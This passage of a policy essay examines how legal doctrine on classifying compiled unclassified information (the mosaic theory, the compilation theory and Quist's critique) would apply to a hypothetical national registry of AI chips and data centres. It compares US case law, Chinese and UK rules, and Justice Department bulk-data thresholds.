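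The government can also label unclassified records as controlled unclassified information (CUI) if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows it to protect them. In September, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that each must have a programme for marking and safeguarding CUI, and must tell contractors which information it covers. Export-control information is already a CUI category, so Commerce could use the label for registry entries without anyone deciding whether the compilation is classified.

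CUI rules would also make it harder for a careless employee to expose the registry. In March, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into AI systems connected to the internet. Without the CUI label, an employee might paste a thousand unclassified entries into a public chatbot to make a table. But the label doesn't apply to records that a company makes for itself and keeps on its own systems, so the vendor's original list would again fall outside the rules.

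### How courts have judged combined information

American judges usually encounter these questions when somebody requests government records. *The FOIA and Classified National Security Information* (Allard and Robinson, 2019), a training presentation by Defense and State Department officials, distinguishes two theories. The compilation theory covers unclassified items that an agency has put into one record, such as a list of intelligence studies by date. The mosaic theory covers items in separate records that would let an expert work out a secret if they were all released, such as every record of arms sales to a friendly country over a long period.

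A compute registry raises the compilation problem. Even if Commerce never built one, a requester could raise the mosaic problem by asking for thousands of individual licence files. The mosaic effect, as defined at the start, can occur in both cases.

The best-known judicial statement of the idea comes from *Halkin v. Helms*, a 1978 appeals court decision. Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the National Security Agency's interception of international messages. They wanted to know whether the agency had obtained theirs, but the government refused to confirm or deny it. The court accepted that even a yes or no could reveal which communication channels the agency was monitoring, because a foreign organisation that had exchanged messages with one of the protesters would know which channels they had used.

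The appeals court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which analysts fit together thousands of seemingly harmless pieces. It also protected details of a programme that congressional investigators had already described in public, rejecting the trial judge's view that this publicity weakened the government's claim. The protesters therefore couldn't get the evidence they needed for their case against the agency.

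The 1978 dispute over titles of National Security Council memoranda, described earlier, was *Halperin v. National Security Council*, brought by Morton Halperin, a former member of the council's staff. The court ruled against him because the dates connected otherwise harmless titles to the news. That reasoning is close to the "association or relationship" in today's order.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a requester wanted the combat-readiness ratings of 168 Army units. Together, the ratings would show an enemy how prepared the force was as a whole and which units were weakest. The appeals court upheld the Army's decision to classify the compiled ratings and wrote that officials' sworn explanations deserved "utmost deference". A national list of data centres with their spare capacity would similarly show both the national total and the differences between sites.

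Five years later, another appeals court considered *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*. The Quaker organisation had asked for indexes to the department's Technical Abstract Bulletin, which listed military research reports. The court accepted the principle that harmless information might become harmful as part of a larger collection.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), although that case didn't depend on classification by compilation. The CIA had paid for research into controlling human behaviour, a project known as MKULTRA. A lawyer and a doctor asked for the names of the institutions and private researchers who had taken part, of which there were at least 80 and 185 respectively. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names under a 1947 law that protects intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the institutions'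 names, because an observer might use them to identify the researchers who had worked there.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government used the argument more often. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes two cases the government won. One court let the Justice Department withhold information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks, and another let it close immigration hearings to the press. The second court worried that open hearings could show terrorists what investigators knew and, through gaps in the evidence, what they didn't know.

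In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), a different appeals court rejected the argument for closing immigration hearings. Its judges feared that the government could use the mosaic theory to close any hearing, since almost any fact might be revealing when combined with others. They wanted officials to justify secrecy case by case. This is a fair objection to the theory in general, but both disputes concerned access to hearings, where the press has constitutional arguments that it usually lacks when it asks for an agency's files.

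A court would therefore probably uphold a decision to classify Commerce's registry if an official plausibly explained what the entries revealed together. That ruling would be weak evidence that the registry was dangerous, because judges defer to officials' predictions and rarely test them. The rulings from 1978 to 1987 concerned earlier rules, so they show how judges think about combined information rather than what section 1.7(e) means.

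### Location tracking and the Fourth Amendment

The same reasoning has helped people who want to keep information from the government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and courts have had to decide whether tracking someone in public counts as one. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for nearly a month. Anyone could have seen each trip, but the appeals court held that a month of trips revealed far more about the driver's life than any single trip.

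When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority ruled for the driver on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the device to the car. In separate opinions, Justices Alito and Sotomayor were sympathetic to some version of the mosaic argument. A year later, a federal judge used the argument against the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr asked how a court could decide when enough pieces had accumulated to form a mosaic.

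The Supreme Court came closest to the theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain days of phone-location records from a network company. In its latest ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court largely avoided Kerr's question. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had a warrant ordering Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied the locations without names. The police then narrowed the list in steps until Google gave them three names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

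The government argued that about two hours of data were too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three on 29 June. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan found no precedent for applying the Fourth Amendment only once police conduct "goes too far", according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable.

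The law therefore protects even a short record of phone-location data like Google's, so judges don't have to count hours to decide whether a demand for it is a search. An equivalent rule for compute records would protect every entry from the start. Officials would not have to choose a threshold, but they would have to restrict harmless entries that inspectors and companies use every day.

*Chatrie* probably won't help companies resist chip tracking. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental". The case concerns the privacy of people who carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and tracking a server in a rack doesn't reveal anyone's movements. Companies may have a better argument from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which hotel owners challenged a rule that made them show their guest registers to police on demand. The Supreme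 Court ruled that the owners must have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker, but it did not object to the city requiring them to keep the registers.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules on pooled data may reach further than the American ones. Article 36 of its revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect on 1 May 2024, covers data that becomes a state secret when combined or linked. Government bodies and other organisations must strengthen their protection of such data, and the secrecy authorities must set up controls against leaks that result from combining or linking it.

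The article names linking and accumulation separately, so it clearly covers a collection that is sensitive because of its size, a case section 1.7(e) leaves uncertain. It sets no number of records at which the duty begins. The law defines state secrets by their connection to national security and interests, and by a legal procedure for designating them. It lacks the American requirement that the government own or control the information, so Chinese officials could more easily treat a private company's list of AI chips as a state secret.

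The law may also affect people who study Chinese computing. A researcher in China who mapped AI data centres from public tenders and company announcements would have less reason than Epoch AI to assume the map was lawful just because its sources were public. Such a map isn't explicitly secret under the article, but the vague wording could discourage people from making one.

The UK government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and places most of it at OFFICIAL, the lowest level. A large collection of OFFICIAL records may need stronger protection than its individual entries, but its size doesn't automatically move it to a higher level. Officials could, for example, limit bulk downloads and monitor searches while still letting ordinary staff look up single entries.

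This would suit a compute registry well. An inspector who needs one address could get it without a high-level clearance, and a thief who wanted all the addresses would face stronger defences. American agencies can impose similar controls on unclassified databases, so they could keep the registry well protected without classifying all of it.

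## Does it make sense to classify a collection of unclassified facts?

Some classification professionals thought that officials should not classify a collection of unclassified facts. If a rival can collect every fact on a list, it can write the list itself, so classifying the government's copy achieves little. Arvin Quist, the classification officer at Oak Ridge, made this case at length in his 1991 report *Classification of Compilations of Information*.

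Quist proposed that officials should not classify a compilation if every item in it is unclassified, even in context, and the compiler has added no substantive information. He had in mind collections that a clerk could put together, such as a map of land ownership drawn from public records. He argued that classifying these wastes money, and that staff who see "Secret" on something nobody can protect will take the label less seriously elsewhere.

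### Quist's argument

Quist began with what some classification officers call the keystone principle. Energy Department guides forbid officials to divide classified information so that every part is unclassified. If a secret photograph were cut into jigsaw pieces and every piece were unclassified, anyone could collect them and rebuild the photograph, so officials must keep at least one piece secret. Quist applied the principle in reverse, reasoning that if no piece is secret, the whole photograph can't be secret either.

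The Atomic Energy Commission had taken the same view in a 1958 bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." In 1950, however, it had told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of Secret documents if someone could combine them to estimate Top Secret information accurately. Quist thought this advice was wrong.

His second argument was that releasing a compilation of unclassified items does zero damage, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. Officials may classify information only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, so releasing a single unclassified item does zero damage by definition.

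Quist knew that compilations sometimes seemed to reveal secrets. He thought this usually meant that someone had earlier failed to classify an item that should have been secret. In his view, officials should judge each item as if every reader were an expert who already knew all the related unclassified information. For example, the Defense Department classified lists of unclassified research titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research. Quist replied that if the trends needed protection, the department should have classified the individual titles, because otherwise an adversary could collect them and see the same trends.

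He suspected that the department made such mistakes partly because it marked documents paragraph by paragraph, which made connections between paragraphs easy to miss. He admitted this was an oversimplification. A compute registry could have the same problem if its software marked each row without considering the others.

The later history of those research titles partly supports Quist. In 1976 a federal court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry in an index of them. Every title was unclassified, so the department had to release the whole index, although the court didn't decide whether officials could classify a compilation. After the American Friends Service Committee sued over the same series of bulletins in the 1980s, the department replaced them with a publication that left out certain information. This suggests that it could have separated the sensitive parts from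 the rest earlier.

### When the compiler adds something

Quist made an exception for compilers who use expert judgement. An expert may select the reliable figures from a larger collection, or comment on how accurate they are. Officials can then classify the result if what the expert added is secret, either on its own or when combined with the original facts. For example, a clerk might list 50 buildings that newspapers have called AI data centres. An analyst who crosses out the 38 that are really warehouses has added information that was not in the newspapers.

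However, Quist applied the exception loosely. In the revised version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he used it to explain the 1978 ruling on the National Security Council's list of memoranda, because the compiler had included the memoranda's dates. But if copying a date counts as adding substantive information, most useful compilations qualify for the exception and the rule forbids very little. He was stricter about the Army's combat-readiness ratings, objecting that a reader could deduce the Army's overall strength from the ratings themselves, so the compiler had not added it.

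A compute registry could qualify for the exception even on a strict reading. A collection of exporters' declarations is only a compilation, but a successful ping or an inspector's visit adds evidence that a declaration is true. Quist's rule would therefore let officials classify the confirmed list if they could show that the confirmation itself was sensitive.

### Do zeros add up to zero?

Quist's sum works only if damage is additive, which the mosaic effect denies. For two facts, the full sum is

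damage from both = damage from A alone + damage from B alone + extra damage from combining them

Quist's version leaves out the last term. In the earlier example of Hall 3, the project's location and the hall's power draw are harmless separately, so the first two terms are zero. Together they reveal the project's power use, so the last term is nonzero.

His advice to assume an expert reader partly repairs the argument. If officials judge each release against everything they have released before, the sum becomes

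total damage = damage from the first release + extra damage from the second + extra damage from the third + …

This sum already includes the combination, so if every term is zero, the total really is zero. But an item's classification now depends on when officials consider it. They can release either fact about Hall 3 first without harm, but must then keep the other secret.

Some unclassified items probably also carry a small risk of damage, because officials should leave doubtful cases unclassified. Quist conceded in a footnote that his sum could also fail if officials weighed risks against benefits. Suppose releasing any one of ten reports does 1 unit of damage and brings 3 units of benefit. Officials who weighed each report separately would release all ten. But if the public learns the same thing from each report, releasing them all still brings only 3 units of benefit and does 10 units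 of damage.

### Where the keystone principle fails

The keystone principle works well for Hall 3, because officials can protect the secret by withholding either fact. It gives much less guidance when no single item is decisive. Suppose a rival would learn something important from any 300 of 1,000 location records. The principle correctly implies that officials must protect at least 701 of them, but it doesn't help them choose which ones, since the records are all alike.

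Officials usually make one classification decision for a whole type of record, in a classification guide. Under Quist's rule, they could classify all 1,000 addresses, leave them all open, or classify 701 at random. Classifying them all would make inspections harder, and classifying 701 might mean that an inspector needs a security clearance to visit one office but not the one next door. A rule for compilations would let officials leave single addresses open and keep the full list secret.

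The principle fails completely if people can get any single item but not all of them. For example, callers could ask an intelligence agency's operator for one number but couldn't have the phone book. Quist assumed that an adversary can obtain any unclassified information, but some unclassified information isn't public. Commerce, for instance, could keep a licence file confidential without classifying it.

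American judges disagreed about this in a case over the Army's readiness ratings. The trial court thought that withholding the full set was pointless because different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army answered that it would notice such an attempt very early and refuse, and the appeals court ruled in its favor. The Army's answer is reasonable when one office handles all the requests, but much weaker when dozens of companies hold the records and none of them can see what the others have released.

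### The Defense Department's "added factor"

The Defense Department accepted much of Quist's position. Under its 1982 rules, officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, but they could do so "in unusual circumstances" if the combination "provides an added factor that warrants classification".

One example of an added factor was a set of items that became sensitive when associated with each other. Quist agreed that officials could classify an association, such as the fact that an ordinary component belongs to a secret weapon, but he considered this separate from classifying a compilation.

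The two sides were therefore closer than they seem, since both would protect a link between a customer and a data centre if the link was sensitive. They disagreed mainly about long lists of similar items, where compiling the items adds only how many there are or how complete the list is. If section 1.7(e) of today's order doesn't cover quantity alone, it mostly covers secrets that Quist would also have protected, but by classifying the association or the individual items.

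The department's own advisers had criticised the practice decades earlier. In 1956 the Secretary of Defense asked a committee to examine how the department classified information. Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, chaired it, and the other members were retired senior officers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The Coolidge Committee cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible", by which it meant trying to keep information secret when officials could no longer withhold it.

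Quist gave this criticism extra weight because the committee's members had so much experience handling secrets. It is still an opinion rather than evidence, and it is most convincing for facts that are already public. It has become more convincing for those facts since 1956, because AI agents can now do much of the collecting for a few dollars. It has little bearing on records that have never left a government office or a company's servers.

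### Description and argument

In December 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published a critique of how the government used the mosaic theory in freedom of information cases. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he considered the theory "essentially valid" but thought the government had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse.

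If a journalist asked Commerce how many AI chips American companies have sent to Frankfurt, an official could refuse on the grounds that an adversary might combine the number with other information. The journalist could show that the number is useless when combined with satellite images, company reports and local permits, but the official could always suggest that the adversary has something else. Pozen said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that such a claim is "pretty much impossible to rebut", which he thought made it attractive to agencies whose reasons for secrecy were otherwise weak. In 2011 Charles Davis, who had studied government secrecy for 20 years, told Defense Media Network that the mosaic theory was ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything that officials called dangerous.

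Pozen also pointed out that people combine information all the time, so every dispute about secrecy is partly a mosaic case. He therefore saw no reason for judges to be more lenient when a government lawyer uses the word "mosaic".

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes between the theory as a description and as an argument. The description, that minor facts can become significant in combination, is uncontroversial. The controversy begins when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting information about them. The Yale experiment of 1951, for example, is good evidence for the description, but it doesn't show that any particular list should be secret. To justify secrecy, officials also need to explain what a rival would learn from the list and why keeping it secret would prevent that.

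Courts have reached different conclusions about similar claims. In 2004 a judge accepted the FBI's argument that some apparently harmless statistics would be dangerous when combined with public information. At about the same time, in *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, another court ordered the government to release summary statistics on searches that the FBI could conduct without immediately telling the target. The government had argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt, but the judge examined this reasoning independently and found it too weak. At the time of Pozen's interview, this was the only freedom of information case in which the mosaic argument had lost.

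Some mosaic claims can be tested, however. In a 2017 case that the Department of Justice cites in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act, the State Department wanted to withhold the names of some countries in an alphabetical list. It argued that an expert in American diplomacy could predict from a gap in the list which country belonged there. A sceptical judge could test this by showing the list to an expert and asking for a guess.

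Commerce could be equally specific about a registry by showing a judge, in a secret statement if necessary, how power readings reveal the dates of a training run. The judge could then ask whether a rival could get the same dates elsewhere.

### How closely do judges check?

The Freedom of Information Act requires judges to decide for themselves whether an agency has properly classified the records it withholds. In practice they rely mostly on written statements from the agency. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, tested whether the quality of these statements affected the result.

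She collected rulings issued after President Obama's order of December 2009. She examined every case she found outside the appeals circuit for Washington, DC, and a random sample of cases from within it. She scored the government's statements from 0 to 3 without looking at the outcomes. She gave a 0, for example, to a statement that a record contained "intelligence sources and methods" with no further explanation, and a 3 to a statement that described a specific harm and explained how disclosure would cause it.

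| Score | Decisions | Government won | Undecided | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

"Undecided" mostly means that the judge asked for more information or sent the case back. The government lost outright in only five of the 106 decisions. The quality of its statement had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, and Perlin concluded that most courts "rubberstamp" the government's claims.

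Perlin's strongest evidence is the government's 16 wins with clearly inadequate statements. Her claim that the quality of the statements made no difference is weaker, because the sample is small. The government won 9 percentage points more often with the best statements than with the worst, but the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so she could have missed a fairly large effect. The scores also depend on her judgement, although ten Yale students who rescored some of the statements gave the same average scores. She also studied all national-security withholdings under the act, and mosaic claims are only some of these.

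An earlier study by Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg, which Perlin cites, covered rulings in Washington from 1974 to 2012. People who challenged such withholdings in the trial court won fully or partly in six of 163 decisions (3.7%).

Perlin doubts that the government's high win rate comes from giving up weak cases before they reach a judge. She estimates that the National Security Agency reverses itself on appeal in about 0.2% of its withholdings and the CIA in about 0.7%. But these percentages include the many withholdings that nobody appealed, so they don't show how often an agency reverses itself when someone appeals.

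Closer checking has exposed mistakes. In the 1980s *The Washington Post* sued the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The case involved 2,000 documents, so the court took the unusual step of appointing an expert to review a sample. After the expert questioned the secrecy of some documents, the department released many, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The department had not told the court that it was withholding a published article.

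### The government's case for deference

The government's best argument is that intelligence officers know things that judges don't. An officer may know what a rival has already collected and which piece it is missing. The Department of Justice adds that any prediction of harm is somewhat speculative, and cites a 1980 ruling that judges would be "overstepping" if they demanded proof of actual harm. This is reasonable, since nobody can prove the effects of a disclosure that hasn't happened. A judge also can't take back a list released by mistake, but can later release one that was wrongly withheld.

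Another argument is constitutional. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority to classify information comes primarily from the Constitution rather than from Congress. If so, judges should perhaps be slow to overrule the president's officials.

Perlin replies that Congress has repeatedly told judges to review these decisions afresh. She thinks a judge does not intrude on the president's power by merely checking whether officials have followed the president's own order. She accepts that agencies know more about national security, but points out that they are not neutral, because officials may be blamed for releasing something harmful but rarely damage their careers by being too secretive.

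Pozen's position is between the two. He thought judges should defer to plausible arguments without "abdicating" their role. Some judges already do this. In a 2018 case about military detainees, for example, a court let the government withhold information about the detainees' movements and health, but ruled that the government had not properly classified their reactions to news of a transfer.

Judges have less reason to defer to officials' expertise when the other pieces of the mosaic are public. A CIA officer may know far better than a judge which messages a foreign spy service has intercepted. But Commerce officials are not obviously better than Epoch AI's researchers at working out what permits and satellite images reveal about a data centre, so a judge could reasonably ask both.

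Perlin would require agencies to estimate the probability of harm as well as its size. The three levels of classification reflect only how bad the damage would be. For a mosaic claim, an official would have to multiply several probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that a rival has the other pieces, a 50% chance that it then draws the right conclusion and a 20% chance that it then acts on it, the probability of harm is 5%. These numbers would be guesses, and officials who wanted secrecy could inflate them. But officials would at least have to state each step, so the other side could dispute it.

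### Which chip records would have to be secret?

If the United States owned the invented registry of twelve sites and decided that the full list was secret, Quist would first ask what secret the list reveals, and then which records a rival could use to work out that secret.

| The secret | What officials would have to protect | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Where site 1 is and roughly how big | Its entry, its building and air-quality permits, and satellite images of it | No |
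| That the defence ministry rents site 7 | The customer's name, and any contract notice that gives it away | Probably, if nobody has published it |
| When Quill trained its model | Site 1's power readings | Probably, if Alder and its electricity supplier protect their copies |
| The country's total number of chips | The entries for the large sites, and outside evidence of their size | Only partly |

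For site 1, the keystone principle applies to the permits, because the generators they list often indicate a site's peak power. Keeping the site's size secret would require keeping the permits secret too. But state or local agencies usually issue them, so a federal official normally couldn't classify them.

Congress could try to restrict access to the permits by law. Neighbours would then lose a way to find out what the site may emit, but rivals would keep any copies they had already downloaded, and satellites would still show the cooling equipment. Applied here, Quist's conclusion is hard to avoid, and officials shouldn't classify the location or approximate size of site 1 because they can't keep either secret.

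The Defense Department could answer that the registry contains more than the permits do, because it gives the exact number of chips and officially confirms that they are there. It would be consistent for officials to classify that information and leave the permits unclassified, but the benefit may be small. If they withheld only site 1's entry, a rival could estimate from satellite images that the site has between 71,000 and 140,000 chips. Adding the 100,000 chips at the other sites would give the rival a national total between 171,000 and 240,000, compared with the true total of 200,000.

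The power readings and the ministry's name are easier cases because each is sensitive by itself or in a short series. Quist would classify those fields without needing a special rule for compilations, and the rest of the registry could stay open to inspectors.

The special rule is most useful for small sites. Suppose the country also had 500 small server rooms with AI chips. A permit for one of these buildings might mention a generator, but so would a permit for a supermarket. The permit could stay public because it doesn't reveal the AI chips inside. An inspector would have to look up each address in the registry to learn about them. A single address wouldn't matter much to a rival, but the full list might matter a great deal, because satellites would probably miss most of the sites.

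Under Quist's approach, the government would have to classify all 500 addresses or none, so a rule that protects only the full list makes more sense here. But that rule would protect only the government's copy, and a spy could still steal the operators' own inventories.

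## At what level does compute data become strategic intelligence?

A rule that leaves single addresses open but protects the full list needs a threshold for how complete a list must be before it is protected. E. Smith raised this problem in 1982 in a journal for classification managers, using a hypothetical in which the location of each of 500 American missile silos was unclassified but the full list was classified.

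No number between 1 and 500 stands out as the point where a list of silos becomes dangerous. One more silo adds very little to what a rival already knows, so if a list of 23 is harmless, a list of 24 should be too. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a list of all 500 is harmless, and the same reasoning in reverse, starting from a dangerous list of 500, makes even a list of one dangerous. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, because nobody can name the grain of sand that turns a few grains into a heap.

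Strategic intelligence is knowledge that would change a rival's plans, so those plans are a better guide to the threshold than the number of locations on a list. Suppose a rival is considering a surprise attack on 500 missile silos. If it knew only 23 locations, it would still face 477 missiles and would probably drop the idea. A rival willing to attack if no more than ten missiles would survive would need 490 locations, and a more cautious one would need all 500. The threshold therefore depends on the rival's plan, which officials rarely know.

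An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Quist pointed out in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that vague guidance creates a legal problem because employees who apply a classification guide may not make new classification decisions. An employee told to protect a "substantially complete" list has to make one by deciding what counts as substantially complete. A limit of 50 silos would be hard to justify over 40 or 60, but two employees would treat the same list the same way, and software could enforce the limit.

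### Counting devices

A Justice Department rule on Americans' personal data draws lines of this kind. Since 8 April 2025 it has limited what American companies may give to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to people and firms with close ties to them. It covers data sales as well as supplier, employment and investment agreements. Most of its limits apply only to "bulk" data, and the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official questions and answers, lists the thresholds:

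| Type of data | Threshold for "bulk" |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric data | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with passport numbers | 100,000 people |

A company has to count everything it has given the same recipient in the past 12 months. A dataset that mixes several types of data is subject to the lowest threshold among those types. Anonymised data counts too.

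The department acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) that it could justify these numbers only to the nearest order of magnitude. Commenters on the draft named the thresholds they preferred but offered no evidence, and the department learned nothing useful when it contacted them individually. It also found no sign that choosing 100 rather than 1,000 would change the rule's economic side effects. It had better reasons for how it ranked the types of data by sensitivity, since arguing that a genome is more sensitive than a bank record is much easier than defending any particular limit.

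The rule's definition of a "U.S. device" seems to cover servers. The eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the online text of the regulation, defines it as any device that can store or transmit data linked to an American, which many servers can do. A location is "precise" if it is accurate to within 1,000 metres. A street address normally meets that standard, but a location estimated from a ping does not.

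But the rule excludes data that "does not relate to an individual". The department gives the example of a company that tracks its own assets or packages without tying them to the person handling them. Chips in a data centre are corporate assets, so the rule almost certainly doesn't cover a list of them, however long. Although an American company could not sell a Chinese firm the movements of 2,000 American technicians' phones, it could sell the addresses of 100,000 chips without breaking this rule. Other laws or its contracts might still forbid that sale.

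Even if officials extended the rule to servers, a count for each seller would miss what one recipient gathers from many sellers. The department calculated that 50 companies could each give the same recipient the genomes of 99 people without reaching the threshold, leaving the recipient with nearly 5,000. It used this example to argue against raising the thresholds, but the example also shows a gap in the thresholds it kept. Although the rule forbids deliberate evasion, 50 unconnected sellers may not know about each other.

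The rule also does not account for most of what a buyer could learn elsewhere. It does not cover a list of device numbers alone, even if the buyer can get the matching names from an unrelated seller. This makes the rule workable, because a seller can't know what a Chinese buyer already has. But it means the rule addresses the mosaic effect only when the pieces pass between the same or related parties.

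The rule also does not cover inferences on their own. That would be a serious omission for compute data, because a conclusion such as "this country has 200,000 AI chips" may be more sensitive than most of the records behind it.

### Listing sensitive places

The Justice Department's rule sets no minimum number of devices for some places. It lists hundreds of areas by latitude and longitude, and its limits apply to any precise location data from inside them, even if the data concerns only one device. Companies need to count devices only outside these areas, so the rule treats a phone at an air base differently from a phone at a shopping centre.

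A similar list could protect site 7 in the invented registry, where 4,000 chips serve the defence ministry. But companies can obey such a rule only if they know which places are listed, so the Justice Department publishes the coordinates. This does little harm for what it calls "commonly known" military sites. Site 7, however, may look like an ordinary office, and publishing its coordinates would reveal to a rival that something important is inside.

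Officials could hide the site by listing the whole district around it. They could also keep the list secret and check each release themselves. The secret list would work for Commerce's own registry but not for records that companies hold, unless officials told the companies what to protect.

The existing list wouldn't protect a military cluster, because the rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, even inside the listed areas. The rule therefore doesn't cover the location of a server on an air base.

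### Effort saved

Quist considered protecting compilations that would save a rival a lot of work. Officials sometimes classify scientific data that a rival could measure for itself, because making the measurements takes resources that the rival might otherwise use to do harm. They normally do so only if the effort would be substantial. Quist cited 15 person-years as a guide to what counts as substantial, a figure from declassification decisions during the Manhattan Project.

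By that standard, some very revealing work was easy. The Yale group spent 99 person-weeks on its report on the American armed forces. Charles Reeves took eight months to work out how much electricity Soviet plants for making bomb material received. Effort shows how hard information is to get, but not how much it matters.

The line also moves when tools improve. Suppose an analyst needs a week to find and confirm one small data centre. At 48 working weeks a year, 15 person-years would be enough to find 720. If AI agents cut the time to one working day, the same effort would find 3,600. A list of 1,000 sites would then change from secret to open without anyone changing the list. This makes some sense, because secrecy achieves less once a rival can easily make the list itself, but officials would have to keep revising their estimates.

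Quist rejected the idea for a different reason. He thought scientific data deserves protection because producing it takes expertise, whereas a clerk can compile a list. He added that copyright and trade-secret law mostly don't reward the labour of compiling public facts either. The comparison is weak because those laws settle who owns something. Protecting a list forces a rival to spend time compiling its own, and the rival loses that time whether or not the work takes expertise.

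### Adding up the damage

Quist also scored damage in points to decide when a file of classified items should move to a higher level. He gave a Confidential item 1 point, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. Losing a file of 100 Confidential items would then do as much damage as losing one Secret item, so the file should be Secret. This only holds if the items differ in what they reveal, because losing 100 codes that open the same computer system is not much worse than losing one.

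Unclassified items score zero on this scale, so to use it on the registry, officials would have to give ordinary entries a small score. For example, they could give 1 point for every 1% of the country's chips that a set of entries locates. The whole registry would score 100 and site 1 would score 50. But the defence ministry's site would score only 2, the same as an equally large site that served hospitals. Officials could add points for a military customer, but then the score would depend more on their judgement than on the arithmetic.

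Quist found a practical problem with his own scheme. Suppose one report contains 60 Confidential items and another contains 50 different ones. Both reports are Confidential, so an Energy Department employee with the lower of two clearances may read them. But after reading both, the employee knows 110 items, which together would be Secret under the scheme. Quist wondered whether the security office should request a higher clearance for that employee or penalise whoever supplied the reports. He concluded that the scheme was sound in theory but might be too impractical for general use.

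The same thing would happen with the registry. Alder's entries would score 59 points and everyone else's 41, so an auditor could receive each set separately without reaching 100. Software that tracks each person's requests could catch this, unless two auditors each requested one set and then shared them.

### Answering new questions

The remaining test resembles section 1.7(e), which lets officials classify a compilation that reveals an additional association or relationship. To apply it, officials would list the questions a rival wants to answer, then work out which sets of records would let the rival answer them.

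Very small sets of compute data can provide strategic intelligence. The totals for three sites exposed the weak point of Birch's cloud service, and five monthly power readings were enough to date Quill's training run. By contrast, the 100,000 serial numbers at site 1 mainly reveal how many chips are there, which satellite images can already show roughly.

This test comes closest to the definition of strategic intelligence, because it concerns what a rival could do with the answer. However, it depends on officials thinking of the right questions, and they will miss some. A clerk also can't repeat the exercise for every request. It would work best if experts did it once, then turned the results into simple rules, such as never releasing more than one month of power readings for a site.

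### Five tests on one registry

The next table applies all five tests to possible releases from the invented country. It assumes a limit of 1,000 entries, a secret list of places that includes site 7, and the scores described above. It also includes the 500 small server rooms from the last section, with one entry per building, and assumes an analyst would need a week to find each one.

| Release | Over 1,000 entries? | Listed place? | Saves 15 person-years? | Reaches 100 points? | Answers a new question? |
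|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's entry at site 7 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 100,000 chip locations at site 1 | Yes | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Chip totals and power for sites 4, 5 and 6 | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Site 1's power, February to June | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Addresses of 500 server rooms | No | No | No, about 10 | No | Probably |
| The whole registry | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

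The tests give largely the same answer only for the whole registry. The count test protects 100,000 nearly identical entries for a building that satellites can see, but releases the five numbers that date Quill's training run. Its answer for the server rooms depends on whether the list has one entry per room or one per chip. If each room has 20 chips, the list by chip has 10,000 entries and exceeds the limit, although it reveals the same buildings as the list by room.

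"Unclear" in the effort column mostly means that a rival could not get the power readings through any amount of ordinary research. It would have to steal them, buy them or put a sensor near the site, and person-years are a poor measure of the effort involved.

Testing for new questions catches most of the revealing releases but misses the single entry for site 7, which names the defence ministry and so is sensitive without being combined with other records. The list of places catches that entry. In these examples, the two tests together would protect everything worth protecting, and the count and the points would add only the chip locations at site 1. Other assumptions would change some of the answers, especially on effort, but a bare count would still miss short, revealing lists.

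### What matters more than the number of chips?

A random sample shows how little the number of entries matters. Suppose Commerce released 999 of the registry's 200,000 entries, chosen at random, which is just under the limit. About half would be from site 1, so a rival could estimate the site's 50% share of the country's chips, typically to within two percentage points. Even the smallest site, with 1,000 chips, would appear about five times on average. There is about a 99% chance that all twelve sites would appear.

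The Justice Department wrote that a sample of people need not exceed 10% of a population to support conclusions about all of it. For compute, 0.5% is enough because the chips are in so few buildings.

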